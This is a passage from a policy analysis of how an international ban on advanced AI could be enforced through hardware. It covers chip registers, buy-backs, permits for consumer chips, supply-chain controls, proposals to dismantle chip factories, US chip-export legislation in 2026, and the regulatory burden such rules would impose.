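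A closed register of old AI chips might work the same way. Universities and companies could keep using their chips and sell them to other approved owners, and registration would raise the chips' value. The rising price would also make it harder for violators to buy them. If H100s became 20 times as expensive, 80 of them would cost $40 million, too much for most private groups but not for a state.

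However, a closed register does not stop new production. Small illegal devices that turn ordinary pistols into machine guns have spread in recent years, and the authorities recovered more than 5,000 of them between 2017 and 2021. AI chips are far harder to make, so the similar risk for chips comes mainly from foundries that accept orders under a false description.

The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals is the most successful precedent. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries stopped nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and air conditioners, by 1996, and poorer countries had until 2010. People with old car air conditioners still wanted the gas, and smugglers brought it in from countries where production was legal, often labelled as recycled. Estimates of the illegal trade in the mid-1990s reach 20,000 tonnes a year, about 2% of peak world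 production. A ban on AI chips could face the same problem if it gave some countries extra time or allowed a trade in refurbished chips without checking their serial numbers.

A later violation lasted several years. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising even though reported production was close to zero. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the government acted. Air samples revealed the violation, but a running AI chip releases nothing comparable.

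The next table applies these rates to the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have moved into China. The CFC figure compares illegal trade with former production, so it measures the size of a black market rather than a surrender rate.

| Assumed compliance | H100-equivalents left | Possible runs of 10^24 FLOP a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (New Zealand, lowest estimate) | 495,000 | 6,200 |
| 65% (Australia, if there were 1 million banned guns) | 231,000 | 2,900 |
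| 98% (CFCs) | 13,200 | 165 |
| 99.988% (needed) | 80 | 1 |

A buy-back should work better for AI chips than for guns in one respect, because most AI chips belong to companies with accounts, auditors and lawful business to protect. Many of these companies would hand in equipment they had bought innocently, but the owners with the strongest reasons to keep their chips would not. A buy-back can therefore leave investigators with fewer owners to look for, but it cannot enforce the ceiling by itself.

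### Caps, taxes and permits for consumer chips

None of the controls described so far needs to cover phones or laptops. Plan A would leave existing devices alone and act only if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double. According to Astral Codex Ten, governments could then introduce tradable permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or combine the two by limiting only ordinary chips. Scott Alexander also mentions a tax to hold down demand until chips that cannot train AI were ready.

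With tradable permits, governments would limit the total computing power that manufacturers could sell in a year. A manufacturer would need permits for the chips in each device and could buy spare permits from competitors. A tax would instead fix the price and let the total vary. Permits have an advantage for a ban because the total matters more than the price.

Suppose a permit for one H100-equivalent cost $1,000. An RTX 5090 has about a fifth of an H100's 16-bit speed, so its price would rise by around $210, or 11%. A typical phone or PC would need only about a thousandth of a permit and would cost a dollar or two more. The charge would therefore fall mainly on the devices most useful for training. But it would do little to stop a violator, who needs only a few hundred gaming cards and could easily pay an extra $50,000 for them. Caps and taxes can limit the world's stock of consumer compute,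 but they can't keep a small group from buying as much as it needs.

### Consumer chips that train AI poorly

Redesign would address that problem for new devices, but it would be difficult because some current uses depend on much the same arithmetic as training. Games now use AI to sharpen images and generate extra frames, and many owners run small models on their own computers.

Memory offers one way to separate training a model from running one. Training takes about 14 gigabytes per billion parameters, while running a model at two bytes per parameter takes two. A card with 24 gigabytes can therefore run a model about seven times as large as the biggest one it can train. Slow links between cards are an even bigger obstacle to training. Nvidia has already left its fast chip-to-chip connection off recent gaming cards, partly to protect sales of its more expensive products.

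A software limit would be less reliable. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards that detected cryptocurrency mining and slowed it to about half speed. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by the middle of 2022 miners had defeated it more generally. This suggests that a limit on training should be built into the circuits, where a software update cannot remove it, and that it would have to withstand attempts by owners who would profit from defeating it.

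Redesign would also take years to have much effect, since it would not change the roughly 200 million graphics cards already in use. The annotated treaty proposes a quicker measure, restricting research on training methods designed for consumer hardware. This would restrict researchers instead of the owners of gaming cards, but it could not withdraw methods already published.

### Memory, machines and factories

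A state outside the agreement can ignore a register, but it may still depend on a few foreign suppliers. The annotated draft would therefore require the treaty's agency to monitor AI chips from fabrication onwards, including testing, packaging and the production of high-bandwidth memory. Any factory that the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Treaty members could normally sell AI chips to one another, with the agency tracking each sale. Sales of chipmaking machines would need a separate judgement about whether the buyer might divert them or leave the treaty. The agency would normally refuse to let either go to non-members.

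Controls on high-bandwidth memory would cause the least collateral damage, because AI chips use most of it. Lithography machines are harder to control without such damage, because the same machine can print AI chips, phone processors and car chips. The draft would go further and require authorisation to sell non-members any chip made at 28 nanometres or below, which would cover a large part of modern electronics. This would put heavy pressure on countries to join, but it would also give those that stayed out a strong reason to build their own chip factories, which the rule is meant to prevent.

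### Dismantling the supply chain

Krueger's essay proposes eliminating AI chips and the factories that make the most advanced ones, rather than supervising them, under an international commitment that countries could verify. Governments would buy out the affected companies and buy back unaccounted-for chips. They might also monitor people with specialist knowledge to stop them from starting again in secret. Krueger also put the central idea to a Canadian parliamentary committee, arguing that it is feasible because the industry is concentrated, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

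The plan would spare inspectors from verifying how hundreds of thousands of chips were being used each day, because a site without chips needs only an occasional visit. Krueger also sees it as a way to avoid mass surveillance, which governments might turn to later if dangerous AI became cheap enough for small groups to build.

The financial cost would be enormous. Nvidia alone was worth around $5 trillion in late 2025, more than ten times the $450 billion estimated above for all AI chips sold by then. Governments might pay shareholders much less than the market price, but they would face lawsuits and strong political resistance.

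Krueger argues that consumers would lose little besides AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years. Even if so, people still need to replace devices that break, and the most advanced factories make many of the processors inside them. Governments could keep production lines open for phones, which they would then have to inspect, or they could ask manufacturers to return to older designs.

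Closing only the most advanced factories would leave open older ones that can make slower AI chips. Krueger accepts that governments may have to cover those factories too, and that this gets harder the older the chip technology they include. Krueger also concedes that the plan works less well with every year of delay, as chips accumulate and public models become more capable.

Some supporters of a ban disagree with starting from the hardware. ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence directly, argues in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* against banning new data centres in one country, because companies could build elsewhere or get more from the hardware they have, and foreign competitors would carry on. Krueger's international version avoids the problem of acting alone but remains vulnerable to better algorithms.

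### The law in December 2026

Current American law aims to keep advanced chips from rivals and does not limit how much AI anyone may train, but some of it would be useful under a ban. Astral Codex Ten lists rules that the Trump administration adopted in January 2026 as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. Chipmakers must verify who their customers are, ensure that those customers verify their own customers, and certify the physical security of the sites. An independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no faster than declared.

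The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export, starting with location verification. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set the first requirements. According to Legis1, the bill dates from May 2025 and cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0.

A company might not need new hardware to comply. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version of the text, lists regular audits at the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and timed signals to a trusted server. Audits and certificates would also work for old chips, though relying on a certificate means trusting the company that signs it.

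Industry and its critics disagree about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

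The Act excludes consumer hardware, so it would not help against stockpiles of gaming cards. It also applies only to exports, so chips that stay in the United States, which has received most of the world's AI compute, would need no location check.

Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* describes two other bills moving with it. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to foreign competitors. The MATCH Act would make it harder for China to get chipmaking equipment through suppliers in other countries.

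On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). His was the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The package would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, but Congress has not yet passed it.

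A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report illegal exports. It passed the Senate unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). Rahman recommends a similar programme for unauthorised training runs, modelled on one at the US Securities and Exchange Commission that gives informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty.

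Together, these measures would give the United States part of a register of exported chips. A ban would still need new laws to register domestic owners, move their chips or buy them back.

### How heavy is the burden?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, argues in Astral Codex Ten that Plan A's chip rules resemble the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. He was replying to several critics who called the chip rules Orwellian. Under the medicine rules, factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and protect their stock against theft, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. The rules cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but Alexander does not think they have turned the country into a surveillance state. Chips should be easier to regulate because fewer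 and larger companies make them.

He guesses that the AI chip industry would go from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th for how annoying its regulations are. This combines three guesses. His own was a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's was from the 60th to the 97th. He expects prices to rise by perhaps a few percent, which would be outweighed by the general fall of about 30% a year in the cost of computing power.

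That reassurance about price applies better to a managed slowdown than to a ban. When costs fall by 30% a year, they offset a 5% increase in about seven weeks. The draft treaty would restrict work on better chips, and at the 6% annual improvement Rahman assumes under it, this would take about ten months, though 5% is still a small addition to the price of an AI chip.

Critics argue more convincingly that AI chips differ only in degree from hardware that billions of people own. Xanax and aspirin are different drugs, but an RTX 5090 graphics card does the same kind of arithmetic as an H100 AI chip, at about 40% of its 8-bit speed and less than a tenth of its price. Any legal line between them would be a numerical threshold that officials could change.

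Supporters can answer that most devices still fall far short of AI chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says AI chips have tens to thousands of times the performance of ordinary computer processors on AI work, and argues that tracking them would have few effects on anyone else. At present only the best gaming cards approach the threshold, and only in large numbers.

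However, the registration limit would probably have to fall over time, because better algorithms let the same hardware do more, whereas a dose of Xanax has the same effect every year. The limit could reach gaming computers within about ten years. Alexander's comparison would then no longer fit, because the rules would cover ordinary households as well as factories and data centres.

The medical system also tolerates leaks. For years, American pharmacies and clinics with valid licences supplied huge numbers of opioid painkillers to people who misused or resold them. Regulators can accept some diversion of medicines because each stolen pill harms only a few people. A ban that cannot allow 80 chips to go missing would need closer supervision than pharmacies get, and the burden depends largely on how closely governments try to meet that standard.
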